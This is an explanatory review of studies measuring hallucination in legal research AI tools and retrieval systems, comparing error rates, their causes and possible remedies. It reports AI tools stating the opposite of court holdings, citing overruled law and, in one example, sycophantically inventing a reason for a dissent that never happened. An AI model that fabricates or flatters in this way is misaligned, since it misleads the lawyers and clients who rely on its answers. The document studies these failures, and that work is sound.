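The researchers wanted questions like those lawyers research in practice, including ones on which courts disagree or the law has recently changed. They took 40 questions word for word from an existing legal test set and a bar exam course, and wrote or adapted the other 162.

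| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Whether a state court has decided a prisoner's claim "on the merits" if it never mentioned the federal basis for it |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels |
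| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in a named 1994 decision |

They registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before running them (with one exception), so they could not pick out the ones the tools got wrong. They later reworded a few to get a more factual answer, but leaving those out barely changes the results. LexisNexis forbids automated queries, and they pasted every question into each product by hand. They ran Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April and the Westlaw tool in late May.

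For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, with no documents to search. They graded each response as accurate, incomplete (a refusal or an answer without citations) or hallucinated (a false answer or one whose cited sources don't support its claims).

### How often the answers were false

The study shows GPT-4's results only in a chart. *Trust But Verify*, from AI for Lawyers, converts that chart into numbers. The last column below excludes incomplete responses to show what share of substantive answers were hallucinated.

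| System (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of substantive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. With 202 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two systems is about nine percentage points. Lexis+ AI's lead over GPT-4 clearly exceeds that margin, but the Westlaw tool's lead only just does.

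However, only Lexis+ AI gave more accurate answers than GPT-4. The other two tools had lower hallucination rates largely because they gave fewer substantive answers. Ask Practical Law AI, the extreme case, had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but it gave substantive answers to only about 74 of the 202 questions, and about 34 of those answers were false or misgrounded. When it did answer, a lawyer had little more reason to trust the answer than one from GPT-4.

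An incomplete response is still less dangerous than a false one, because it seldom misleads anybody. Ask Practical Law AI also had an obvious reason to give incomplete responses, since it could not search the cases and statutes that most of the questions were about. Thomson Reuters's objection therefore explains the 62% of responses that were incomplete, but not why nearly half of the substantive answers were wrong. The company was marketing the underlying database to lawyers as a source of "accurate answers".

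Westlaw's hallucination rate is partly due to the length of its answers, which average 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If every word carried the same risk, lengthening the Lexis+ AI answers to 350 words would raise the hallucinated share of its substantive answers from 21% to about 31%. Westlaw's share is 44%, so by this rough calculation length might account for a little under half of the gap. Ask Practical Law AI wrote the shortest answers, averaging 175 words, but was wrong about as often as Westlaw.

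Hallucination rates were high even for general research questions, including ones from bar exam practice, and slightly higher for questions specific to a place or time. The tools did best on questions with false premises. Asked for a case showing that government negligence can violate the constitutional right to due process, Lexis+ AI gave case law for the correct rule, that only intentional interference can.

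Retrieval may not explain this result. GPT-4 also handled the false premises well without any documents, although an older version had accepted most of the false premises in the 2023 tests by Dahl and colleagues. The researchers also scored these 22 questions more leniently than the others, counting a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant source.

### Two real cases with the wrong law

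One of Westlaw's errors concerned *Robers v. United States* (2014), a US Supreme Court decision about a man convicted of mortgage fraud. Federal law requires such an offender to repay the victim's loss, minus the value of "any part of the property" the victim has recovered. The banks had lent money and later took possession of the houses that secured the loans. The Westlaw tool wrongly said *Robers* established that receiving this collateral counts as a return of part of the loan money.

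The Court held the opposite. The property that the banks lost was money, so taking over a house returns none of it. Only the cash from selling the house reduces what the offender owes. Suppose a bank lends $200,000, takes over a house worth $150,000, and sells it for $120,000 after prices fall. The offender would owe $50,000 under Westlaw's account of the law, but $80,000 under the actual holding.

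In four of the ten Westlaw errors that Magesh and colleagues print as examples, the answer cites a real case on the right subject and uses words from the statute, but states the opposite of what the court held. Looking up the citation in a database would not reveal the error.

Lexis+ AI made a different mistake with a California case called *Arturo D.* The question was about what the police may do when a driver cannot produce identification. The tool answered that they may search places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet, because the court in *Arturo D.* had upheld such a search. As its source it linked to *People v. Lopez*, which is the decision in which California's highest court overruled *Arturo D.*

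This error would survive a more careful check than the first. *Lopez* exists, it discusses *Arturo D.* at length, and it is good law, so a lawyer who looked only for a warning that the cited case had been overruled would find none. LexisNexis could also fairly call the link hallucination-free in its own narrow sense. In its reply to the study, LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses at More Than Three* times the rate of its rival's product, the company wrote that it had promised "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". (Even this may have been too much. Magesh and colleagues mention a report from 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025.)

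In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, separates wrong answers from correct answers that contain one bad reference or one false statement. He argues that a single error in a correct answer does little harm, because a lawyer who reads the cited cases will notice it, and that even wrong answers often point to useful sources. He concedes that retrieval will not remove errors for "quite some time", and that lawyers would have to check every answer even if only 1% had errors.

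The argument works for *Robers* and *Lopez*, since anybody who read the opinions would see the mistake. It works less well for the many Westlaw answers that stated, without a citation, a rule from an overruled decision. One answer correctly described a doctrine that lets certain courts settle all the issues in a dispute, then added an exception with no source. The wording of the exception appeared only in a search result further down the page, a Missouri decision that the state's highest court had overruled on that point.

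Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added its citations after writing the text and withheld any case that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, a feature designed to keep bad cases out of the answer hid the warning but left in the bad law. The user would then have no case to read, and statements without a source would be the most likely to be false.

### What went wrong inside the tools

The three tools display the documents they have found, though not the exact passages that the model received. By comparing those documents with the answers, the researchers could propose likely causes for each hallucination. They use four:

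- **Naive retrieval:** the search missed the most relevant sources. A bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI found material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.
- **Inapplicable authority:** the answer relies on a document that does not govern the question. Asked about a deadline in bankruptcy, Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in the tax court.
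- **Reasoning error:** the tool had a suitable document and misread it. The Westlaw tool wrote that a court had recognised users' ownership of what they create in *Second Life*, an online virtual world. The passage it cited was describing an announcement by the company that runs the game, which was the defendant.
- **Sycophancy:** the answer goes along with the user's mistake. In a trial run outside the 202 questions, a user asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. She had joined the majority. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that the tool, Ask Practical Law AI, put her dissent down to her views on international copyright.

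The columns show how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated response. They add up to more than 100% because one response could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

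The Lexis+ AI and Westlaw searches led to false answers about equally often. Lexis+ AI's search looks worst in the percentages above because they are shares of each tool's own hallucinations, and Westlaw had about twice as many. Across all 202 questions, poor retrieval contributed to a hallucination in about 8% of Lexis+ AI's responses and 7% of Westlaw's, and inapplicable authority in about 6% and 8%. Reasoning errors contributed in about 5% and 20%, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the tools.

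These figures are approximate. Lexis+ AI's 47% is based on only about 34 hallucinated responses, so it has a margin of error of about 17 points. Magesh and colleagues also stress that they could not isolate a single point of failure in systems whose workings the companies keep secret. When an answer did not reflect the key sentence of a case, they could not tell whether the model had failed to use that sentence or never received it.

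### How much of the difference is due to retrieval?

The comparison with GPT-4 cannot show whether retrieval itself reduces false answers, because the legal tools differ from GPT-4 in other ways too. The Westlaw tool appears to run on GPT-4, but with instructions and processing steps that Thomson Reuters has not published. LexisNexis says that every question to Lexis+ AI passes through at least five checkpoints. The researchers also told GPT-4 "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary" and asked it to cite cases, to make its answers comparable with the legal tools'. The instruction not to hedge probably helps explain why only 8% of GPT-4's responses were incomplete, and a more cautious prompt might have turned some of its false answers into refusals. To isolate the effect of retrieval, someone would have to switch off the search in one of the commercial tools without changing anything else,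 which an outsider cannot do.

The rates also depend on the questions. Magesh and colleagues chose hard ones because lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled and because the companies had made sweeping claims. They say they were not estimating how often the tools go wrong in everyday use.

Replying for Thomson Reuters, Dahn mainly objected that the study included "question types we very rarely or never see." He said the company's own tests put the accuracy of its Westlaw tool at about 90%. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled their disagreements. In a statement quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, said that his company's own analysis also suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, but he gave no figure.

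Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared the 90% with the researchers' 42%, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing. Magesh and colleagues required proper citations as well as true statements. Dahn does not define accuracy, and if his graders accepted an "otherwise correct" answer with a bad reference, that would explain part of the gap. Easier questions could explain more of it. It is impossible to say how much, because the companies have kept their data private, a complaint that LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes from another legal blog. The researchers did release their questions and grades, except for a random half held back so that companies could not tune their products to the whole set.

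The products were changing during the study. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI soon after the April tests and said that its improved search addressed many of the problems. Its advertising also changed. When the company introduced its assistant Protégé in January 2025, it spoke of minimising hallucinations, according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*.

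### Legal tools, ChatGPT with web search, and lawyers

The next large comparison was the *VLAIR* report on legal research, published in October 2025 by Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems. Six large US law firms and others helped to write 200 questions with reference answers. In the first three weeks of July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT, which searched the web by default. Practising lawyers answered the same questions and could use any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then graded each answer without knowing where it came from.

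LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the two companies in the 2024 study, did not opt in to the benchmark and gave no reason. A third large provider, vLex, agreed to enter its tool Vincent AI but withdrew before publication, saying that the test was not designed for enterprise products.

Vals AI lets any company withdraw before the results appear, so a poor score may never be published. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) confirms that at least one major company took part and then kept its results private. It suggests that big brands have more to lose from a comparison, even if they fall short by only 1%. The published scores therefore come only from companies that chose not to withdraw, and they can't be used to judge Westlaw or Lexis. Vals AI also discloses that at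 least one participant is its customer.

The graders awarded up to three points for accuracy. The specialised tools scored between 78% and 81% of the available points and ChatGPT scored 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to LawSites. ChatGPT scored 70% for the quality of its sources, below the specialised tools' average of 76%. Access to a legal database seems to have improved the citations without making the answers more accurate.

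The Vals scores can't be converted into a hallucination rate, because graders gave partial credit. An answer that reached the right conclusion with a small factual error or omission could get two points out of three. An average of 80% could therefore mean that a fifth of the answers got no points and the rest got full marks, or that 60% lost one point for a minor flaw and none did worse. In the second case, many more than one in five could count as hallucinated under the 2024 study's standard, which requires only one false statement. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) nevertheless treats 80% accuracy as a 20% error rate and concludes that roughly one response in five contains errors. The scores also can't show whether the tools improved between 2024 and 2025.

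The systems rarely failed to answer, a clear change from earlier results. Technical faults left four questions unanswered by Counsel Stack and three by Midpage. ChatGPT and Midpage each reported eight times that they could not find the right documents, and Alexi did so twice. ChatGPT often answered anyway from its training data, and the graders sometimes gave it partial marks. Those marks raised its accuracy score, but earlier models tended to fabricate content when they answered without the right documents.

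Each kind of search did better on some questions. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. Three did until Colorado's repeal took effect on 1 July 2025, just as the test began. ChatGPT correctly identified the remaining two, but cited only an article on the subject. The specialised tools, which often search only their own databases, found some of the states or none. On a question about campaign contribution limits, the specialised tools gave the right figures, while ChatGPT sent the user to an official website.

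All the AI products could also misunderstand a question that was easy for a lawyer. One such question asked whether California law lets a buyer cancel a deal, or claim triple damages, if "a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". To a finance lawyer, these words mean a sale of securities. The lawyers got full marks, while the AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered about real estate.

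The lawyers' lower overall score should be read with some caution. They wrote shorter answers, which often lost marks for leaving out something in the reference answer, and they received fewer zeros than the AI products. Artificial Lawyer adds that the lawyers seem to have had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send the work back. The AI products still scored higher on 150 of the 200 questions.

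The test was also easier than the one in 2024. Each question told the system which body of law to search, for example "federal case law", which removed one common source of inapplicable authority. Vals AI did not test finding cases to support an argument or research for court filings. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the report, told Artificial Lawyer that public chatbots have caused the big problems in that last kind of research. One question accidentally tested a false premise by naming the wrong jurisdiction, and the lawyers and three of the four AI products noticed the error.

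The report also doesn't isolate the benefit of retrieval, because ChatGPT searched the open web while the legal tools searched legal databases. Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI attributes ChatGPT's good results both to better use of the web and to underlying models that hallucinate less, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

### Fifty-state surveys in 2026

The 2024 results are now old, and LLRX points out that the study covered neither Protégé nor the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025. Newer products can still mislead, as a federal appeals court found in April 2026 when it criticised a lawyer for false quotations in a brief prepared with CoCounsel.

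A test published in March 2026 includes both publishers, but only for one task. Lawyers often need to know how a rule varies among the 50 states, and Westlaw and Lexis both sell AI tools that they say can survey them all. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested these tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. One question was whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps by deducting them from unemployment benefits. The answer key came from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling.

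The researchers also tested STARA, a research system that some of them had helped build. It tracks each provision's place in the statute, adds the definitions and cross-references needed to understand it, and has a language model judge whether the provision is relevant. For comparison, they give the result of the best standard retrieval system from an earlier study.

| System | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing laws that the system found |
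|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Standard retrieval system | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Both commercial tools did poorly. Westlaw's tool found most of the laws but also reported 596 that were not in the official tables. On food stamps, it correctly answered yes for Alabama but also answered yes for Alaska, citing unrelated sections. Lexis+ AI made far fewer false claims but missed about seven in ten of the existing laws, including Alabama's.

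The published error counts imply that the right answer was yes for only about 40% of the questions, although Afane and colleagues give 50% as the score for always answering yes. If 40% is right, a program that always answered no would score about 60%, better than Westlaw's tool and close to Lexis+ AI.

The gap between STARA and the commercial tools is less certain, because the researchers corrected the answer key only for their own system. When they checked STARA's apparent errors, they found that in many cases it had correctly identified a law that the Department of Labor had missed. On one question, about programmes that help unemployed people start a business, the Department had missed laws in five states, and Lexis+ AI had named two of those states. Applying the same corrections to the commercial tools might raise Westlaw's score, because its tool usually answered yes. It could lower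 Lexis+ AI's score, because when both Lexis+ AI and the Department overlooked a law, the tool's "no" currently counts as correct.

Westlaw's tool also limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers cut most of the background that the other systems received. Lexis+ AI allowed 5,000 characters, so its questions needed no cuts. The limit may have lowered Westlaw's accuracy somewhat in the test, but a lawyer with a complicated question would face the same limit.

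## Do the remaining errors come from the search or from the writing?

A retrieval system can give a false answer because its search missed the relevant law, or because the model that writes the answer misused what the search found. Researchers who studied both parts in 2026 disagree about which matters more. Butler and Butler conclude that search sets the upper limit on how well many legal retrieval systems perform, whereas *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* concludes that better search alone is unlikely to be enough.

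The two teams disagree partly because they counted different things. The search had a large effect on whether answers were correct, but the presence of unsupported statements depended at least as much on the writing model as on the search. Newer models have since replaced the ones both teams tested.

### The case for better search

Butler and Butler paired each of three embedding models with each of two writing models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and left the rest of the system unchanged. The embedding models were Kanon 2 Embedder, from the legal AI company Isaacus, and general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google. All six systems answered the same 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria.

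| Search model | Marked passage found | Correct answers (Gemini / GPT) | Answers supported by the passages (Gemini / GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% / 93% | 95% / 97% |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% / 76% | 96% / 87% |
| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% / 73% | 92% / 82% |

Kanon 2 raised the share of correct answers by 17 to 20 percentage points. Switching the writing model changed that share by only one or two points, which could easily be due to chance.

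The writing model made more difference to unsupported answers, which Butler and Butler call hallucinations. In 100 questions, GPT-5.2 gave three with Kanon 2 as the search model, 13 with OpenAI's and 18 with Google's. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave four with OpenAI's and eight with Google's. GPT-5.2 seems more likely than Gemini to go beyond its passages when they are poor. Better search prevented most of GPT-5.2's unsupported answers, so some fabrication does begin with a failed search.

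The systems sometimes answered correctly without the marked passage. OpenAI's search model found that passage for 52 questions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, paired with that search model, answered 77 correctly, so at least 25 correct answers came without the marked passage. Only four of Gemini's answers in this pairing lacked support, so at least 21 correct answers relied on other passages. Counting how often a search finds one marked passage therefore understates how useful the search is.

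The study gives good evidence that search matters, but weaker evidence that it matters most. On these questions, the three search models differed greatly in quality while the two writing models barely differed, so the choice of writing model had little chance to affect the results. Butler and Butler also did not test ideal retrieval, which would have shown how many errors remain when the search always succeeds.

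They also have a commercial interest in the result. They disclose that they founded Isaacus, which makes the winning search model and sponsored the benchmark. GPT-5.2, one of the two writing models, also graded the answers.

Kanon 2's lead did not carry over to Canadian court decisions, so the best search model for a manual of criminal law may not be the best one for court decisions. Zhao and colleagues, who tested it with free credits from Isaacus, found that it ranked the Canadian decisions slightly less well than the other embedding models did. With passages of up to 8,192 characters and no further processing, it scored 0.388 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality on which a perfect order scores 1. Google's Gemini Embedding 001, which had the lowest correctness in the Victorian test, scored 0.487. A Google model wrote the questions, which might have helped Google's embedding model, but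 an open model from Qwen also beat Kanon 2, with 0.446.

### The case for better writing

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026) analyses answers that the same team had collected for an earlier benchmark. Eight systems answered 149 questions about the GDPR in English and 168 about Luxembourg's civil code in French. Each system combined one of two search methods, BM25 or the embedding model E5, with one of four writing models.

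The table shows the share of answers with at least one claim that neither the retrieved passages nor the reference answer supported. The 2026 analysis calls one of the writing models GPT-4, but Das and colleagues identify it as GPT-4o in the original benchmark.

| Writing model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
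| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |

BM25 was a better search than E5 for these questions. On the GDPR, its passages contained about 86% of the claims in the reference answers, compared with about 66% for E5. On the civil code, the figures were about 91% and 80%. If unsupported claims depended only on search quality, every model would have made fewer of them with BM25.

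Only GPT-5 clearly gave fewer flawed answers with the better search on both the GDPR and the civil code. GPT-4o gave more flawed answers with the better search on both laws, and Mixtral's rate of flawed answers on the civil code tripled. Longer answers explain part of this. GPT-4o's answers on the GDPR averaged 13.5 claims with BM25, the better search for that law, and 6.9 with E5, while about 3% of its claims were unsupported with either search.

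The share of Mixtral's individual claims that lacked support also rose, from 4.7% to 16.4%, so length doesn't explain its result. Das and colleagues note that Mixtral and Llama also used less of the relevant material they received when paired with BM25. Noise in the search results is another possible cause. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which presents the general evaluation method behind these measurements, reports that searches that bring in more of the needed information also tend to bring in more noise.

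Across all eight systems, 654 answers contained at least one unsupported claim, and most of these (397, or 61%) contained only one. A few had many more, including two answers from GPT-5 with E5 search that had eight and nine.

These results show that a better search does not reliably reduce unsupported claims. But the search task was fairly easy. Each system had to search only one law, and BM25 already found most of what a full answer needed, so a better search had little to improve. The writing models ranged from a small open model to GPT-5. By contrast, the Victorian test used a difficult search and two strong writing models.

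The two teams would also grade some answers differently. If the search returns the wrong rule and the model summarises it faithfully, Butler and Butler count the answer as an error, but the August analysis finds no unsupported claim in it. Such cases could be common. When GPT-5 answered GDPR questions with BM25, the reference answers supported only about half of its claims. Another 1.5% counted as hallucinations, and the retrieved passages supported nearly all the rest.

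Das and colleagues treat that remaining half as incorrect and suggest that models often misread or overgeneralise relevant passages. But many of the claims may be true details that the reference answer left out. The hallucination rate excludes them either way, so it is a poor measure of how often a model applies a real rule to the wrong situation.

### Does it matter who is asking?

Das and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the benchmark's questions as if they came from legal experts, officials with some legal knowledge, or ordinary citizens. A legal expert then checked the questions. A typical question from a citizen was at what age a child can consent to the processing of personal data, and a typical one from an expert was when a company may send personal data to a country without adequate safeguards.

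The weaker models had the most trouble with non-experts' questions about the civil code. Llama with BM25 search made an unsupported claim in 26% of its answers to experts, 72% of those to officials and 80% of those to citizens. GPT-5 with the same search did worst with experts, at 12%, compared with about 3% for each of the other groups. GPT-5 also did best on citizens' questions about the GDPR, with either search.

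The August paper reports that expert questions generally led to fewer hallucinations and suggests that precise wording helps. That cannot be a general rule if GPT-5 did worse on expert questions. The citizens' questions in this benchmark were mostly about simple facts, which may have made them easy for a strong model. GPT-4 generated these questions, and real members of the public may ask vaguer ones.

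The type of question also mattered. On 24 civil code questions that asked for a simple fact, Llama and Mixtral with BM25 search each made an unsupported claim in 75% of their answers, while GPT-5 made none. Mixtral also made none when it used E5, so the search method contributed to its errors.

### Questions written by a lawyer

To check the benchmark, a legal expert from outside the team wrote 142 new questions, half on each law. Six of the eight systems answered them, all but the two with Mixtral.

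| System | GDPR, benchmark | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, benchmark | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 | 29.5% | 42.3% | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, E5 | 48.3% | 25.4% | 32.1% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, BM25 | 30.9% | 18.3% | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o, E5 | 20.1% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5, BM25 | 20.1% | 22.5% | 8.3% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5, E5 | 36.2% | 18.3% | 22.0% | 25.4% |

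The researchers conclude that the main trends held up. The Llama systems still tended to have the highest error rates, but the best system changed. GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest error rate of the six on the civil code benchmark but tied for fourth on the expert's questions about that law, where its claim-level error rate rose from 1.2% to 11.8%. GPT-4o with E5 did best on both sets of new questions, with three flawed answers out of 71 on the GDPR.

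GPT-5 also no longer benefited from BM25. Its rates were slightly lower with E5, but with 71 questions on each law, the gaps could be due to chance. The ranking of systems on questions written by a model may not hold for questions written by a lawyer.

### False premises in retrieval systems

One benchmark question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR does not require this, but according to the researchers, many systems answered as if it did.

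A better search may not help much with questions that rest on a false premise, because a law rarely lists what it does not require. If the Westmark tenant asks when the state's highest court overruled *Ortiz v. Bell*, a perfect search will return *Ortiz* but probably no passage stating that the case is still good law. The writing model has to detect that nothing it received supports the premise.

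The benchmark has only 13 false-premise questions, eight on the GDPR and five on the civil code. With BM25 search, Mixtral made an unsupported claim in all five of its civil code answers, and GPT-5 made none in any of its 13 answers. One answer changes the civil code rate by 20 percentage points, so these rates are very imprecise.

The lawyer's set is more informative. It has 26 false-premise questions on the GDPR and, judging from the published percentages, another 31 on the civil code. Across the six systems, about 30% of the answers to these questions contained an unsupported claim, compared with about 19% of the answers to general research questions. All six systems had a higher rate on false-premise questions about the GDPR, but on the civil code this was true of only four, the exceptions being the two GPT-4o systems.

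An answer that correctly rejects a false premise can still contain an unsupported detail, so these rates do not measure how often a system accepted the premise. False-premise questions were the easiest kind in the 2024 test of commercial tools, which graded them more leniently.

### Why are some strict rates higher than the ordinary ones?

Five of the 16 strict answer-level rates on the benchmark are higher than the corresponding ordinary rates, although the strict rates count only contradicted claims. One of the five is the rate for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code.

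The original benchmark explains the ordinary rates. Das and colleagues used Ru and colleagues' definition of hallucination, which excludes any claim that a retrieved passage supports. The claim-level figures in the two papers match. The strict rates come from a different method, which labels each claim by comparing it with a reference text. The August paper does not specify which text.

The figures would make sense if the strict rate was based on the reference answer alone. For example, if a model repeated the dissent in *Ortiz*, a retrieved passage would support the claim, so the ordinary rate would exclude it. But the reference answer would contradict the claim, so the strict rate would include it. The researchers have not confirmed this explanation.

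Even with the right text, the strict rates would be unreliable. An expert identified seven real contradictions in the GDPR claims. The automatic checker found one of them, and its precision of 2.6% implies that it wrongly flagged about 37 other claims. On the civil code, it found eight of 24 contradictions and wrongly flagged about 25 claims. The August paper suggests that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4o at avoiding outright contradictions, but this depends on the strict rates and so needs better evidence.

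### What happens when the search cannot choose the wrong cases?

Zhao and colleagues came closest to separating search errors from writing errors. They tested three models on questions about Canadian law under two conditions. In the ordinary condition, the system searched 1,117 documents. In the ideal condition, it could draw passages only from the documents that legal experts had chosen for each question.

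| Writing model | Claims supported by passages, ideal | Claims supported by passages, ordinary | Claims supported by reference answer, ideal | Claims supported by reference answer, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 78.4% | 76.6% | 58.1% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 79.8% | 74.5% | 62.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 74.9% | 71.0% | 57.9% | 42.0% |

Choosing the right documents raised agreement with the reference answers by 14 to 16 points but reduced unsupported claims by only 2 to 5 points. At least a fifth of the claims still had no support, even though every passage came from a decision or law an expert had picked. The search therefore strongly affected what the answers covered, but most of the unsupported claims would have appeared even with the right documents.

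Both comparisons have weaknesses. Agreement with the reference answers understates the quality of answers based on other good cases. When experts reviewed the search results for 30 questions, they found that a fair number of the documents missing from the answer key were relevant. Some of the apparent harm from ordinary search therefore comes from answers that differ from the reference answers without being less accurate.

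Groundedness has the opposite problem, because a faithful summary of an irrelevant case gets a perfect score. Search could also still fail in the ideal condition, since the system had to find the right passages within the chosen documents. The model judge rejected many valid claims, so the true share of unsupported claims is lower than the table shows.

When the researchers reviewed rejected claims, they nevertheless found errors that no search could have prevented. One answer attributed a British Columbia decision to the courts of Yukon, where the user lived, even though the text showed the court and province. Another concerned solicitor-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. The retrieved document said the privilege prevented a certain disclosure, but the answer cited it for the opposite. A third applied the test for a different privilege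 because both privileges appeared in the same document.

### When the right passage is present, and when it is missing

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on the 100 questions from the Victorian benchmark without a search. They gave the models the right passage alone, the right passage among nine distracting ones, or ten distracting passages with everything on the topic taken out. The models had to answer using only those passages.

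A model judge rated an answer ideal only if it was correct, complete and fully supported. The models were supposed to decline to answer when the right passage was missing.

| Source of the distracting passages | Ideal answers with the right passage | Correct refusals without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | – |
| Chosen at random | 64.0% | 95.0% |
| Found by BM25 | 61.8% | 74.0% |
| Found by the embedding model Nomic | 57.5% | 73.8% |

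Even when the models were given only the right passage, about a third of the answers failed. In more than half of these failures, the model gave no usable answer, usually because it declined to answer. One question was whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. The passage stated that a court *may* excuse a juror who cannot be impartial. One model correctly inferred that the answer was no, while another replied that the passage did not contain enough information.

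Distracting passages made the models decline more often. The models attempted 81% of the questions with the right passage alone and 75% with BM25's distractors. In both conditions, about 82% to 83% of the attempted answers were ideal. Franzone and colleagues attribute most of the damage to worse answers, but their BM25 figures suggest that most of it came from declined questions.

The right-hand column shows how errors in search and writing combine. Random passages rarely fooled the models because they were obviously irrelevant. Passages on a similar subject led them to answer about a quarter of the time when they should have declined. An unwanted answer of this kind takes two failures, so its frequency is roughly:

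Share of unwanted answers = share of questions where the search fails × share of those where the model answers anyway

Suppose a search misses the necessary law for 48% of questions and the model answers anyway in 26% of those cases. The model would then give unwanted answers to about 12% of all questions. A search that misses only 14% would reduce this to about 4%. Keeping the poor search but getting the model to answer anyway in only 8% of misses would also reduce it to about 4%. The miss rates come from the worst and best search models in the Victorian test, although a real search that misses the marked passage often finds another useful one.

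This explains how a better search can reduce fabrication even when the fabrication comes from the writing model. It doesn't explain errors that a model makes when the right passage is in its prompt, such as the reversed statement about privilege.

### Which remedies work?

Developers can try to rank passages better, keep out law that does not apply, or stop the model from making claims it cannot support. Researchers have measured how these changes affect ranking far more often than how they affect false answers.

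**Reranking and repeated search.** Zhao and colleagues tested a reranker and a form of repeated search. In the repeated search, a model drafts an answer, the system adds the draft to the query, and the cycle runs three times. A draft answer tends to use legal vocabulary, so it can match a decision that the original question would miss. For the Westmark tenant, a draft that mentions a "lessor" and a "security" would bring *Ortiz* up the ranking. These are the NDCG scores with passages of up to 4,096 characters:

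| Search model | Single search | With reranker | With repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 | 0.394 | 0.429 | 0.431 |
| Qwen 3 Embedding | 0.433 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.419 | 0.443 | 0.457 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.489 | 0.470 | 0.521 |

Repeated search improved every model's ranking score by 0.03 to 0.04. Reranking helped less consistently and made the best search model worse. Isaacus made both the reranker and Kanon 2, which may be why reranking helped Kanon 2 most. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how either step changed the number of unsupported claims. The effect is probably small, since even restricting the search to expert-chosen documents reduced those claims by only 2 to 5 points.

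A model can also control the search, choosing what to look for next. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) compared two such systems on general-knowledge questions after removing the passages that contained the answers. One could return passages that were merely similar in meaning, while the other used logical queries that required particular words. The system with logical queries gave unsupported wrong answers 8.3% of the time, compared with 12.8% for the other, and declined to answer more often. The researchers think that repeated failures to find the required words give the model a clearer sign that the answer is not there. The comparison did not measure how much either system improved on a single search, and results may differ for legal questions.

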